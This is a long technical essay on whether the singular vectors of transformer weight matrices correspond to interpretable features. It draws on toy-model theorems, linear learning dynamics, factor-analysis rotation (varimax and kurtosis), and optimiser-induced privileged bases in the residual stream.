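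The two directions coincide if the features are isotropic, because Σ_X is then a multiple of the identity matrix and whitening changes only the length of a vector. Franco and colleagues state this as a corollary. The directions also coincide if x₁ is orthogonal to every other feature, even if the others are spread unevenly, because Σ_X then leaves the direction of x₁ unchanged. The toy model's target features end up orthogonal to all other features, which helps explain why the match there is so close.

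The proof uses the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the head's attention weights equal the target weights on every input. Two lists of scores give the same softmax output only if they differ by a constant, and subtracting the first key's score from the others removes that constant. This gives rᵀ(Ω − Ω_T)(s_j − s₁) = 0 for all tokens that can occur, where Ω_T is the matrix that produces the target scores. Because the tokens vary in every direction, Ω must equal Ω_T.

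The whitening, however, comes from the choice of Ω_T. The precise version of the theorem defines the target matrix as a multiple of (Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ and proves that no other matrix does as well. This choice is reasonable because the score should ideally be 1 for the target pair and 0 for every other pair. That is usually impossible with more features than dimensions, and the whitened matrix is the least-squares compromise. The simulations use a different target, computed directly from the feature strengths, which a QK matrix can't always reproduce, so Theorem 1 supports the simulations but doesn't quite cover them. The theorem also identifies the best solution but doesn't show that gradient descent on W_Q and W_K will find it.

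Theorem 2 covers features that are nearly isotropic. Write Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X), so that E_X measures the unevenness of the query features, and define E_Y likewise. If both have size ε (measured as the most they can stretch a vector of length one), the angle between the singular vector and the feature satisfies

sin(angle) < τ/(1 − τ), with τ = 4ε² + 4ε,

provided that τ is below 1. The proof bounds the difference between the trained matrix and x₁y₁ᵀ, then applies Wedin's theorem, a standard result that limits how far a small change to a matrix can turn its leading singular vectors. For ε = 0.05, the bound is about 15 degrees. Beyond ε of about 0.11 it exceeds 1 and allows any angle at all. The four features in the plane have ε = 0.5, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, even though their cosine of 0.89 is fairly high.

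Real features appear to be much less even than this. Franco and colleagues used the directions learned by sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for the features of the smallest version of GPT-2, with 24,576 directions for each of its 12 layers. They found values of ε between 10 and 55. Theorem 2 gives no guarantee near that range, so they tested such values experimentally. They fixed 20 isotropic features in 10 dimensions, stretched them all along one random direction until ε reached a chosen value of up to 50, and trained only the head. Even at values close to the highest in GPT-2, the mean cosine between a target feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75.

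That number is less impressive than it looks, because a random direction in ten dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest of ten orthogonal axes. The experiment also started with exactly orthogonal target features and distorted them along a single direction, whereas a language model's features may be uneven in many directions.

Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X, which undoes the whitening, improved the match considerably, as Theorem 1 implies it should. In the plane example, this multiplication turns (2, −1) into (3, 0), the direction of x₁. Σ_X is unknown for a real model because computing it requires knowing the features. Under the theorem's assumptions, Σ_X is proportional to the covariance of the tokens, which researchers can measure. But one of those assumptions is that features occur independently and equally often, which surely isn't true of the features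 of language.

Theorem 3 instead fixes the QK matrix and lets features vary. One pair, x₁ and y₁, already lies along the top singular vectors, while a second pair, x₂ and y₂, is free. The loss is the attention loss plus a penalty proportional to the square of y₁ · y₂. If some arrangement reaches the lowest possible attention loss with y₂ orthogonal to y₁, then every best solution has them orthogonal, because any overlap adds to the penalty and the attention loss can't go any lower to compensate. The penalty stands in for the reconstruction loss, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from including it. The theorem doesn't address the harder question of whether training a language model puts similar pressure on the features a particular head uses.

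### Several pairs, equal targets and shared features

Theorem 1 doesn't cover heads with several target pairs. For those, the argument is that an ideal QK matrix is a sum of terms t_i x_i y_iᵀ, one for each pair, where t_i is the pair's strength. This sum is an SVD only if the x's are orthogonal to each other and the y's are too. Otherwise the singular vectors are mixtures of features, as in the earlier example of "country" and "year". The case for alignment across a whole head therefore depends on features becoming orthogonal during training. The evidence for this is the simulations and the two-pair setting of Theorem 3.

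Orthogonal features aren't sufficient either, because the strengths must also differ. Suppose two orthogonal pairs both have strength 24. The QK matrix is then 24(x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ), which equals

24(x₊y₊ᵀ + x₋y₋ᵀ), where x₊ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, x₋ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and likewise for y.

Both expressions are SVDs of the same matrix. The singular vectors in the first are the features, while each singular vector in the second has a cosine of only 0.71 with each of two features.

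In every run with several pairs, Franco and colleagues gave the pairs different targets. For all the robustness tests they chose 24, 21, 18 and 15 so that the pairs would differ enough in attention after the softmax, and for the larger runs they used steadily falling values. They report no run with equal targets. The simulations therefore show that singular vectors line up with features whose strengths are already well separated. In a language model nobody sets the strengths, and if two are close, even without being equal, the singular vectors would be sensitive to small changes in the weights.

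The main runs also have no more target pairs than the head has dimensions. In an appendix, Franco and colleagues gave a head of dimension 5 between five and ten pairs, and a head of dimension 10 between ten and twenty. The pairs with the highest targets still had a singular vector each, while those with the lowest targets shared the one with the smallest singular value. The head can't separate features that share a singular vector, so it may respond to a feature from one pair combined with a feature from another. Most singular vectors still matched a single feature, but that doesn't mean most features had their own singular vector. If a head with 64 dimensions uses several hundred features, this pattern would give only the strongest 63 or so their own singular vectors.

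The toy model also has only one head, so only that head and the reconstruction loss influence how its features are arranged. In GPT-2-medium, 16 heads read the same 1,024-dimensional stream in each layer, and so does the MLP. A head with 64 pairs of mutually orthogonal features would take up as many as 128 dimensions. Eight such heads with no features in common would fill the stream, leaving no room for the other eight. Heads can share features, and Franco and colleagues cite evidence that some singular vectors are nearly identical across heads. But changing a shared feature's direction to benefit one head would affect the others that use it. The toy model crowds 60 features that its head doesn't need, whereas in a real model the crowded features would be ones that other parts of the model use.

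These gaps make evidence from trained language models important. The true features of such models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints. If singular vectors align with features, a few of them should account for most of a head's attention to a token.

### What linear networks learn first

A much older result gives another reason to expect singular vectors to emerge from training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks that multiply an input by two matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function in between. They trained the networks by gradient descent on squared error and summarised the data in a matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs. The SVD of this matrix gives a list of "modes", each linking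 an input pattern to an output pattern with strength s.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the weights start suitably small, the modes don't interact. Let a be the strength of a mode in the first matrix and b its strength in the second. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − ab), and b at a rate proportional to a(s − ab). If a = b, their product m = ab grows at a rate proportional to 2m(s − m). Growth is slow at first because m is small, then speeds up, and levels off as m approaches s. Growing from a small starting value ε to near s takes about (1/s) ln(s/ε).

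Strong modes are therefore learned well before weak ones. For ε = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 takes about 2.1 units of time to learn, and a mode of strength 1 takes about 6.9. When the stronger mode is essentially learned, the weaker one has reached only 6% of its final strength. At the end of training, the product of the two matrices has the same singular vectors as the data's correlation matrix.

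A QK matrix is also a product of two trained matrices with no nonlinearity between them, and the toy head's pairs aligned in order of strength, as the linear theory would suggest. The exact solution doesn't apply to the head, because its loss involves a softmax and its features move during training. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network, but they warned that this similarity probably depends on the task.

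The theory gives singular vectors a special status through training, but it ties them to the statistics of the data, which may not match the features a model uses. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same three researchers, illustrates the modes with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The first mode treats all four alike, the second separates animals from plants, and the others separate bird from fish and tree from flower. These distinctions are sensible, and the network learns the broad one before the finer ones. But no single mode represents "bird". The closest is "bird minus fish", so if "bird" is the feature, recovering it requires combining several singular vectors.

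In this solution, training fixes the patterns at the network's input and output but no particular axes in the hidden layer. If V and U hold the data's input and output patterns, the two trained matrices are R√A Vᵀ and U√A R⁻¹, where A contains the current strengths of the modes and, when the initial weights are small, R is an arbitrary rotation. By analogy, training could single out directions that a head reads from in the residual stream without singling out any in the head's own query and key space.

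### Low-rank training in nonlinear networks

Recent work extends parts of this picture to networks closer to transformers. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a common account of learning in stages that covers convolutional and attention-based networks. Training slows near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes, then escapes and adds a new component to the solution. In linear networks, each new component raises the rank. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyzes deep ReLU networks that start with small weights. It proves that along the best direction of escape from the first saddle, the top singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other in that layer, or at least twice as large in layer 16.

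Attention matrices behave similarly in simplified models. In *Focus and Dilution* (2026), the query and key matrices stay small during the first stage of training while other weights settle into a rank-one form. Once the query and key matrices start to grow, they approach rank one relative to their overall size if the matrix driving their growth has a unique largest singular value, according to *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025). This condition again requires unequal strengths, and it concerns the first component a head learns, which is the easiest case for alignment.

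Other results identify a subspace but no axes within it. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient descent changes the weights of these MLPs mostly within a small subspace determined by the initial weights and the first gradient. The theorem covers the first layer of a two-layer network whose second layer stays fixed. For K outputs, the subspace has 2K dimensions. In one experiment with 32 input dimensions and four classes, the middle 24 singular directions of the first layer hardly moved during training. Those singular vectors are largely left over from the random initial weights, so it would be a mistake to interpret them as learned concepts.

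It's unclear how much of this applies to language models. The theorem requires the number of outputs to be less than half the number of input dimensions, but GPT-2 has about 50,000 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, and computes them from a residual stream of about a thousand dimensions. Xu and colleagues also leave self-attention to future work.

The order in which modes appear also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to roughly the same size. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show that a simplified version of Muon learns all the modes of a linear network at the same rate, so the weakest are complete first. If two modes of strength 1 and 4 start equally small, their singular values stay equal until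 both reach 1, so the SVD can't separate them before then.

Random variation between training batches partly restores the order in which modes are learned. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that when this noise is large compared with the gradient, Muon's average update becomes roughly proportional to the gradient again, and strong modes are learned faster than weak ones. In the paper's experiments on vision and language models, smaller batches led to representations of lower effective rank.

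*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) found that the spectra of the query and key matrices settle within the first quarter of training. The Muon optimiser left these spectra two to three times flatter than the more established AdamW did. Flatter spectra have singular values closer together, so individual singular vectors may be less well determined in models trained with Muon. The toy experiments of Franco and colleagues all used AdamW and well-separated targets, so they can't show whether alignment survives with Muon and flatter spectra.

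## The rotation problem in factor analysis

Unless features are nearly orthogonal and differ in strength, singular vectors may span the right space while each mixes several features. Psychologists face the same problem in factor analysis, where they explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. Infinitely many sets of abilities explain the same scores equally well, and psychologists and statisticians have argued for nearly a century about whether any one set is more real than the others.

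### Many sets of factors, one fit

Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, write the model as

x = Λf + u + μ.

Here x lists one person's scores on p tests, μ lists the average scores, and f lists the person's levels on m factors, with m smaller than p. The matrix Λ contains the loadings, which are how much each factor contributes to each test. The last term, u, covers measurement error and anything specific to a single test. The psychologist observes only x and has to infer the rest.

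Suppose there are four tests and two uncorrelated factors, each with variance one. Here are two possible sets of loadings:

| Test | Verbal | Mathematical | General | Verbal minus mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| reading | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| algebra | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.49 |
| geometry | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.49 |

The covariance between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. With either set of loadings, this is 0.65 for vocabulary and reading and 0.16 for vocabulary and algebra. The two theories of ability predict the same covariances because turning the axes of the first by 45 degrees gives the second. Applying the SVD to the verbal and mathematical loadings produces the other set, with the general factor first.

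Anderson and Rubin state the problem for any number of factors. Replacing Λ by ΛM and f by M⁻¹f leaves the predicted scores unchanged for every invertible matrix M. Requiring the factors to be uncorrelated with variance one rules out every M except rotations (and reflections), and they call the remaining ambiguity the problem of rotation. Removing it for m factors takes m(m − 1)/2 further conditions, which is one for two factors but 2,016 for 64, the number of dimensions in a typical attention head. Anderson and Rubin add that an analyst cannot distinguish between rotations from the scores if the factors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, or if the analyst looks only at means, variances and covariances.

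Charles Spearman's original theory had a single general factor, so there was nothing to rotate. When other psychologists introduced several factors and began rotating them, Spearman and many others objected that the data gave no reason to prefer one rotation over another (Rohe and Zeng, 2020, *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*). Rohe and Zeng quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi making a similar objection more recently: if rotating the factors has no consequences, "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

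The objection applies equally to leaving the factors unrotated, because an analyst who doesn't rotate still has to interpret the axes the algorithm returned. Anderson and Rubin regarded conditions imposed only to obtain a unique answer as a mathematical convenience, "more or less arbitrary" and without psychological meaning (quoted in Bing, He and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*).

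### Simple structure and varimax

Louis Leon Thurstone, who developed factor analysis with several factors in the 1930s and 1940s, wanted each factor to be a "scientifically meaningful category". He proposed choosing the rotation that gives each test as few nonzero loadings as possible, and called the result simple structure. In the table above, the verbal and mathematical loadings come close to simple structure, since each test depends almost entirely on one factor. The other two columns contain no small loadings.

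Thurstone's 1947 book gives five rules for recognising simple structure. Every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and every factor should have a good number of tests that do not load on it. The other three rules compare factors two at a time. Several tests should load on one factor of the pair but not the other, many should load on neither, and only a few should load on both. When the tests are plotted against any two such factors, most points fall near the origin or along two "radial streaks", which lie on the axes if the rotation is right. Thurstone wrote that a round cloud of points without streaks "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

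Thurstone rotated factors by hand, judging by eye. Henry Kaiser later dismissed this practice as scientific nonsense, according to an account of Kaiser's work published by the journal Psychometrika. John Carroll had published the first formula for the purpose in 1953, and others soon proposed equivalent ones under the name quartimax. Quartimax simplifies the rows of the loading matrix, so that each test loads heavily on few factors. Kaiser noticed that every test could then load heavily on the same factor, which brings back a general factor. In 1958 Kaiser published varimax, which simplifies the columns instead. For a matrix U with n rows and k columns, it chooses the rotation R that maximises

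v(R) = Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢⱼ² )² ], where L = UR.

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared entries in column j. It is large when a column has a few big entries and many near zero. In the example, all tests have the same squared loading on the general factor, and likewise on the contrast, so both variances are zero and v = 0. The verbal and mathematical columns each have squared loadings of 0.64, 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which give v ≈ 0.20, the highest value for any rotation of these loadings.

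If the columns of U are orthogonal unit vectors, as singular vectors are, the second term is the same for every rotation. Varimax then maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the entries, which makes it equivalent to quartimax. Rohe and Zeng (2022), in a revised version of their paper, use a single point on the unit circle to show why this favours zeros. If x₁² + x₂² = 1, then x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = 1 − 2x₁²x₂², which is largest when one of the coordinates is zero. With many points, each point's sum is largest when an axis passes through it, and the best axes run along the streaks.

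### Why a rotation can be correct

None of this answers Spearman. Varimax returns axes for any data, even a round cloud of points, which has no preferred directions, and factors that are easy to interpret could still be wrong. Textbooks have long reported that rotation helps interpretation without explaining why.

If several random variables are independent and their joint distribution is unchanged by every rotation, they must be Gaussian. James Clerk Maxwell used this theorem in 1860 in a theory of gases. For two independent variables with densities f(x) and g(y), the joint density is f(x)g(y). If rotation leaves it unchanged, it depends only on x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. Only an exponential function turns this sum into a product, so f and g both have the Gaussian form, a constant times e^(−cx²). The rotation problem therefore can't be solved for independent Gaussian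 factors, the case Anderson and Rubin mostly considered. If independent factors have any other distribution, the data contain some information about their axes.

Kurtosis measures one such trace. For a variable X with mean η, it is

κ = E[(X − η)⁴] / (E[(X − η)²])²,

where E denotes an average. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Variables with heavier tails, meaning more extreme values for the same variance, generally score above 3, and statisticians call them leptokurtic. For example, take a variable that is 0 nine times in ten and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its variance and its average fourth power are both 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1/0.01 = 10.

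Mixing independent variables brings kurtosis closer to 3. If two independent variables each have a kurtosis of 10, their sum has a kurtosis of 6.5, and so does their difference. Varimax, which looks for large fourth powers, can therefore distinguish the original variables from mixtures of them. Suppose k independent factors have mean zero, variance one and kurtoses κ₁ to κₖ. If Oᵢⱼ is the cosine between factor i and candidate axis j, the expected sum of fourth powers is

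3k + Σᵢ (κᵢ − 3) Σⱼ Oᵢⱼ⁴.

The squares Oᵢⱼ² in each row add up to one, so the inner sum is at most one, and it equals one only when an axis coincides with factor i. If every κᵢ exceeds 3, the total is therefore largest when each factor lies along an axis. Two factors with a kurtosis of 10 score 20 on their own axes and 13 on axes rotated by 45 degrees. Two Gaussian factors score 6 at every angle. If the kurtoses are below 3, as for uniform variables, the true axes have the lowest score, so varimax selects different ones.

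Rohe and Zeng use this calculation to show that varimax can estimate the true factors in a statistical model. Their model is a data table whose expected value is ZBYᵀ, where Z contains factors for the rows, Y contains factors for the columns, and B links the two. They prove that, once the row and column averages are subtracted, the table's left singular vectors are the whitened row factors turned by an unknown rotation, so the SVD finds the space the factors span but not their axes. If the entries of Z are independent and leptokurtic, varimax undoes the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the factors undetermined. The estimate approaches the true factors as the table grows, even if nearly all of the table's entries are zero.

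The same theory explains why Thurstone's rules work. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that equals zero with probability above 5/6 (but not always) has a kurtosis above 3, provided its kurtosis exists. For a variable that is always 0 or 1, about 79% zeros is enough. So a psychologist who checks a rotated solution for zeros is also checking whether varimax had the kind of data it needs. The zeros don't show that the factors are independent. However, in the 2022 version of their paper, Rohe and Zeng treat independence as a sufficient condition and argue that varimax usually works with correlated factors too.

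### Newspaper articles and academic journals

Rohe and Zeng's first example was a table of 300,000 New York Times articles and 102,660 words, with a 1 wherever an article contained a word. They rescaled and centred the table and computed 50 principal components, which here are singular vectors. They dropped twelve that a few unusual articles dominated. The remaining singular values fell sharply after the eighth, so they kept eight components. Plots of these components against one another showed clear radial streaks that did not line up with the axes. Varimax took about two seconds to rotate the axes onto the streaks.

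This is good evidence that the articles have a structure that isn't visible in the unrotated singular vectors. If the data had been Gaussian, there would have been no streaks to find with varimax. The plots don't show whether each streak corresponds to a subject a reader would recognise, and the paper doesn't list the words that belong to each one.

The 2022 version replaced the newspaper with citations among 22,688 academic journals, and there the factors do have recognisable subjects. With ten factors, the most characteristic words in the journals' titles indicated fields such as medicine, cell biology, psychology and neuroscience, economics, and dentistry. Rohe and Zeng also analysed 144,136 abstracts that mention factor analysis and judged eleven of the 50 factors to be artefacts or anomalies, so a varimax axis isn't guaranteed to mean anything.

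The subjects also depended on how many factors they asked for. With ten factors, three leading statistics journals loaded mainly on the computing and economics factors, and the *Annals of Probability* loaded on mathematics. With 50, all four journals loaded on one factor for probability and statistics, which split into two with 100. Rohe and Zeng think there is no single correct number and that the choice depends on the analyst's purpose. Even a well-justified rotation therefore does not determine how finely to divide a subject. The same question arose for the GPT-2 head that might represent recordings and journals separately or treat both as media.

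### How much data varimax needs

The Royal Statistical Society published the paper with comments from other statisticians, several of whom examined when varimax fails. Han and Zhang (2022) prove in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* that, for k factors of fixed kurtosis, varimax almost certainly returns the wrong rotation in large problems unless the number of observations grows at least as fast as k². Slightly more than k² observations is enough, but the requirement rises as the kurtosis approaches 3.

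The reason is that an axis can pass straight through a single observation. With k factors of variance one, an observation lies about √k from the origin. Its projection onto an axis pointing at it has a fourth power of about k², which adds about k²/n to the average over n observations. When n is small compared with k², this false axis can outscore a true factor. This can happen even without measurement noise, since Han and Zhang assume that the analyst sees an exact rotation of the factors.

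Low kurtosis can do as much damage as noise. Pensky (2023), in *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, simulated two factors with different kurtoses and measured the error in the recovered factors, on a scale where the factors themselves have a typical size of one:

| Kurtosis | Noise level | Error, 100 observations | Error, 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
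| 4 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With a kurtosis of 3.25, five times as much data hardly helped, even though there was no noise at all.

The choice of rotation rule matters as well. Chen and Xu (2023), in *Discussion*, compared varimax with a rule that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries. That rule recovered the factors better when half of their values were exactly zero, while varimax did better when the factors had heavy tails but no zeros. Both rules favour something like simple structure, but an analyst who doesn't know the true factors has to guess which rule suits them.

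The rotation with the highest varimax score can also be hard to find. Rohe and Zeng's guarantee applies to that rotation, but a search can get stuck at one that only scores higher than its neighbours. Bing and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no existing algorithm for the usual varimax problem is guaranteed to find the best rotation. Their own method finds the axes one at a time, and they prove that it recovers the factors when it starts from a suitable point.

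### The same freedom in a weight matrix

For a weight matrix W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values, any two rotations R and S give

W = UΣVᵀ = (UR)(RᵀΣS)(VS)ᵀ.

UR and VS have orthonormal columns, as U and V do, and all these factorisations reproduce W exactly. In general, only the SVD has a diagonal middle matrix, which connects each input direction to exactly one output direction. Rohe and Zeng's method rotates each side separately without constraining the middle matrix, which is generally not diagonal.

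A diagonal middle matrix is convenient, but a network does not obviously need one. Hoff criticised the use of the SVD in data analysis on the same grounds, saying that it selects a factorisation by "arbitrary identifiability constraints" that do not come from the data.

A small example shows what the constraint can do. Imagine an attention head with two mechanisms. If the attended token is French, which the residual stream marks along b₁, the head writes a₁, which favours French words. If the token is Spanish, which the stream marks along b₂, the head writes a₂, which favours Spanish words. Its OV matrix is

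W = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ.

Let all four vectors have length one and let a₁ and a₂ be orthogonal, but let b₁ · b₂ = 0.5, perhaps because both markers include something common to Romance languages. The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of WᵀW = b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ. This matrix multiplies b₁ + b₂ by 1.5 and b₁ − b₂ by 0.5, and the singular values are the square roots of these numbers:

| Singular value | Right vector | Cosine with b₁ | Left vector | Cosine with a₁ |
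|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | (b₁ + b₂)/√3 | 0.87 | (a₁ + a₂)/√2 | 0.71 |
| 0.71 | b₁ − b₂ | 0.50 | (a₁ − a₂)/√2 | 0.71 |

The SVD describes the head as detecting "French or Spanish" and "French rather than Spanish", so neither mechanism appears in the table. In the same way, it turned verbal and mathematical ability into a general factor and a contrast. Both output singular vectors would probably have readable token lists, with French and Spanish words together at one end of the first and at opposite ends of the second.

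The difference matters when editing the model. The original head responds to the input b₁ with a₁ + 0.5a₂, so a French token boosts French words twice as much as Spanish ones. Deleting the weaker singular pair changes the response to 0.75a₁ + 0.75a₂, and the head then responds identically to French and Spanish tokens. Deleting one of the actual mechanisms would leave the other intact.

The two singular values are well separated here, so this differs from the earlier problem of equal singular values. The mechanisms are equally strong, so the gap comes entirely from the overlap of b₁ and b₂. The SVD is more likely to recover mechanisms of unequal strength. If the French mechanism were twice as strong, the top singular pair would have cosines of 0.96 with a₁ and 0.99 with b₁, but the second right vector would still have a cosine of only 0.80 with b₂. As in the toy models of Franco and colleagues,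 the improvement is largest for the strongest mechanism.

Rotating the two left vectors by 45 degrees recovers a₁ and a₂ exactly. This output-side rotation also recovers the inputs, because a₁ᵀW = b₁ᵀ and a₂ᵀW = b₂ᵀ. Rotating the right vectors alone can't recover b₁ and b₂, because they are 60 degrees apart and the rotated vectors stay at right angles. In the closest rotated pair, each vector has a cosine of 0.97 with its true direction. The middle matrix then has 0.97 on its diagonal, and its off-diagonal entries are 0.26 because the mechanisms' inputs overlap.

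But we can't tell from W alone that 45 degrees is the correct angle. Choosing it requires more information, such as that a₁ affects only French words and a₂ only Spanish ones. Their token scores would then be sparse, and varimax could use those scores to find the rotation. The rotation problem therefore undermines the special status of singular vectors, but it doesn't make every basis equally good, since another basis is better if this sparse structure exists.

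### Where the comparison with test scores breaks down

In a comment on Millidge and Black's post about GPT-2, a reader compared their singular vectors with the dimensions of latent semantic analysis, which are interpretable "at least if you use varimax rotation". Millidge and Black did not rotate their vectors, so either GPT-2's singular vectors are already close to a simple structure, or some of the readable ones are mixtures, as in the French and Spanish example. Their top singular vector, which mostly tracks how common a token is, resembles an unrotated general factor because it relates to every word without describing any particular one.

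Researchers know a weight matrix exactly, unlike a table of test scores, so they don't have to separate factors from measurement error. Its rows also aren't a sample of people or documents. The statistical theory depends on whether factors are independent across observations, and it isn't clear what should count as an observation in a weight matrix. The coordinates of the residual stream are a doubtful choice because the architecture doesn't single them out. MLP neurons and vocabulary tokens are better choices, and some researchers have already applied rotation rules to weights expressed in terms of tokens.

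This choice also determines whether there are enough rows. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 singular vectors, so k² is 4,096. The residual stream has only 768 coordinates, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Han and Zhang's theorem doesn't specify the constants and assumes independent entries, so it can't give a precise limit for GPT-2. Still, it suggests that varimax could easily return the wrong axes if applied only to the stream's coordinates.

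Rotation also requires deciding how many singular vectors to rotate together. In an attention head, the architecture limits the number to 64. An MLP output matrix can have as many singular vectors as the residual stream has dimensions, and rotating all of them can produce any orthogonal basis of the stream. Rotating only the top few requires a cut-off, which can change the factors, as it did with the academic journals.

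The most important difference is that a weight matrix is part of a working network. An interpretability researcher can remove a direction from the weights and run the model again, whereas a psychologist can't remove someone's verbal ability and retest them. The researcher can also look at which directions earlier layers write and later layers read. In the example, measuring the stream on French and Spanish text could reveal b₁ and b₂ directly, which no analysis of W alone could do. Two rotations that fit the same weight matrix equally well can therefore lead to different predictions about the rest of the model. In some parts of the network, though, there may be no individual axes that matter, because everything that uses the space would work equally well after a rotation.

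## What a transformer's symmetries leave free

A researcher can rotate the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream without changing any prediction, as long as the weights change to match. Many interpretability researchers conclude that axes in the stream can be special only if something breaks this symmetry, meaning that some operation in the network or step in its training gives a different result in rotated coordinates. The stream's coordinates did turn out to be special, apparently because of the optimiser. Singular vectors need a separate argument because they depend on how one measures lengths and angles rather than on the choice of coordinates.

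### Why the stream's coordinates should mean nothing

Suppose we replace every stream vector x by Rx, where R is a rotation. We also replace each matrix W that writes to the stream by RW, and each matrix W that reads from it by WRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity, every layer receives the same numbers as before. The embedding writes to the stream and the unembedding reads from it, so the token scores don't change either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, for an idealised class of networks, any invertible matrix M, which typically mixes every coordinate with every other, can take the place of R if M⁻¹ takes the place of Rᵀ.

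If the coordinates are arbitrary, a feature should be spread over all d of them, with about 1/√d of its length in each. But Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

They reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through the model and counted any value with magnitude above 6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had at least one outlier, and this number increased from earlier to later layers.

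The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also measured kurtosis, the statistic that explains when varimax works. They computed it across the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged over many tokens. In a space this large, the entries of a random direction look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3, and so do the entries of a sum of random directions. A stream whose features point in random directions should therefore score 3. The model's activations scored far higher in their original coordinates, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

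A high score shows that the coordinates are special. A score of 3 doesn't rule this out, because features aligned with the coordinates would also produce it if their strengths were Gaussian. The test covers only the axes it is applied to, so another set of axes could still be special even if the stream's coordinates score low.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm, the normalisation step before each layer, was an obvious possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and both operations depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a simpler version, which only divides the vector by its root mean square and applies one gain to all coordinates. This operation is the same in any rotated coordinates. The model performed just as well, and its activations were at least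 as heavy-tailed as before. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found outliers with every standard normalisation they tried, including one with no trained parameters.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding errors as another cause. Computers lose digits when they add a very small number to a very large one, so a model might do better by keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model with the simpler normalisation. Its loss was about 3.02 before the rotation. The rotation tended to raise the loss, but by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

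Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer's output goes through the same rotation before entering the stream, and through the reverse rotation when a layer reads it. The layers therefore all work in one set of coordinates, while the stream uses another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own rotation. Both models can represent the same functions as an ordinary transformer, and both learned equally well.

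| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's coordinates | Kurtosis in the layers' coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | far above 3 | (same coordinates) |
| shared rotation | about 3 | far above 3 |
| independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The outliers follow the coordinates in which the layers compute, and they become large only when all the layers use the same coordinates. If rounding had made the model depend on the standard coordinates, forcing it to work in many unrelated ones should have hurt its performance, but it did not. Elhage and colleagues considered this strong but not conclusive evidence against rounding. The most likely remaining explanation was Adam, the optimiser they had used for training.

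### How Adam singles out coordinates

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This evens out step sizes across weights, but it makes the update depend on the choice of axes.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is always (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1) whatever the axes. Adam moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41), and Adam's step is along (1, −1). Rotated back, that step is along (1.41, 0), which changes only the first weight.

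Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached that explanation by ruling out other causes. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested it directly in *From Attention to Activation* by training GPT-2 models with different optimisers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also divides by the root of the average squared gradient. It was about 3 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

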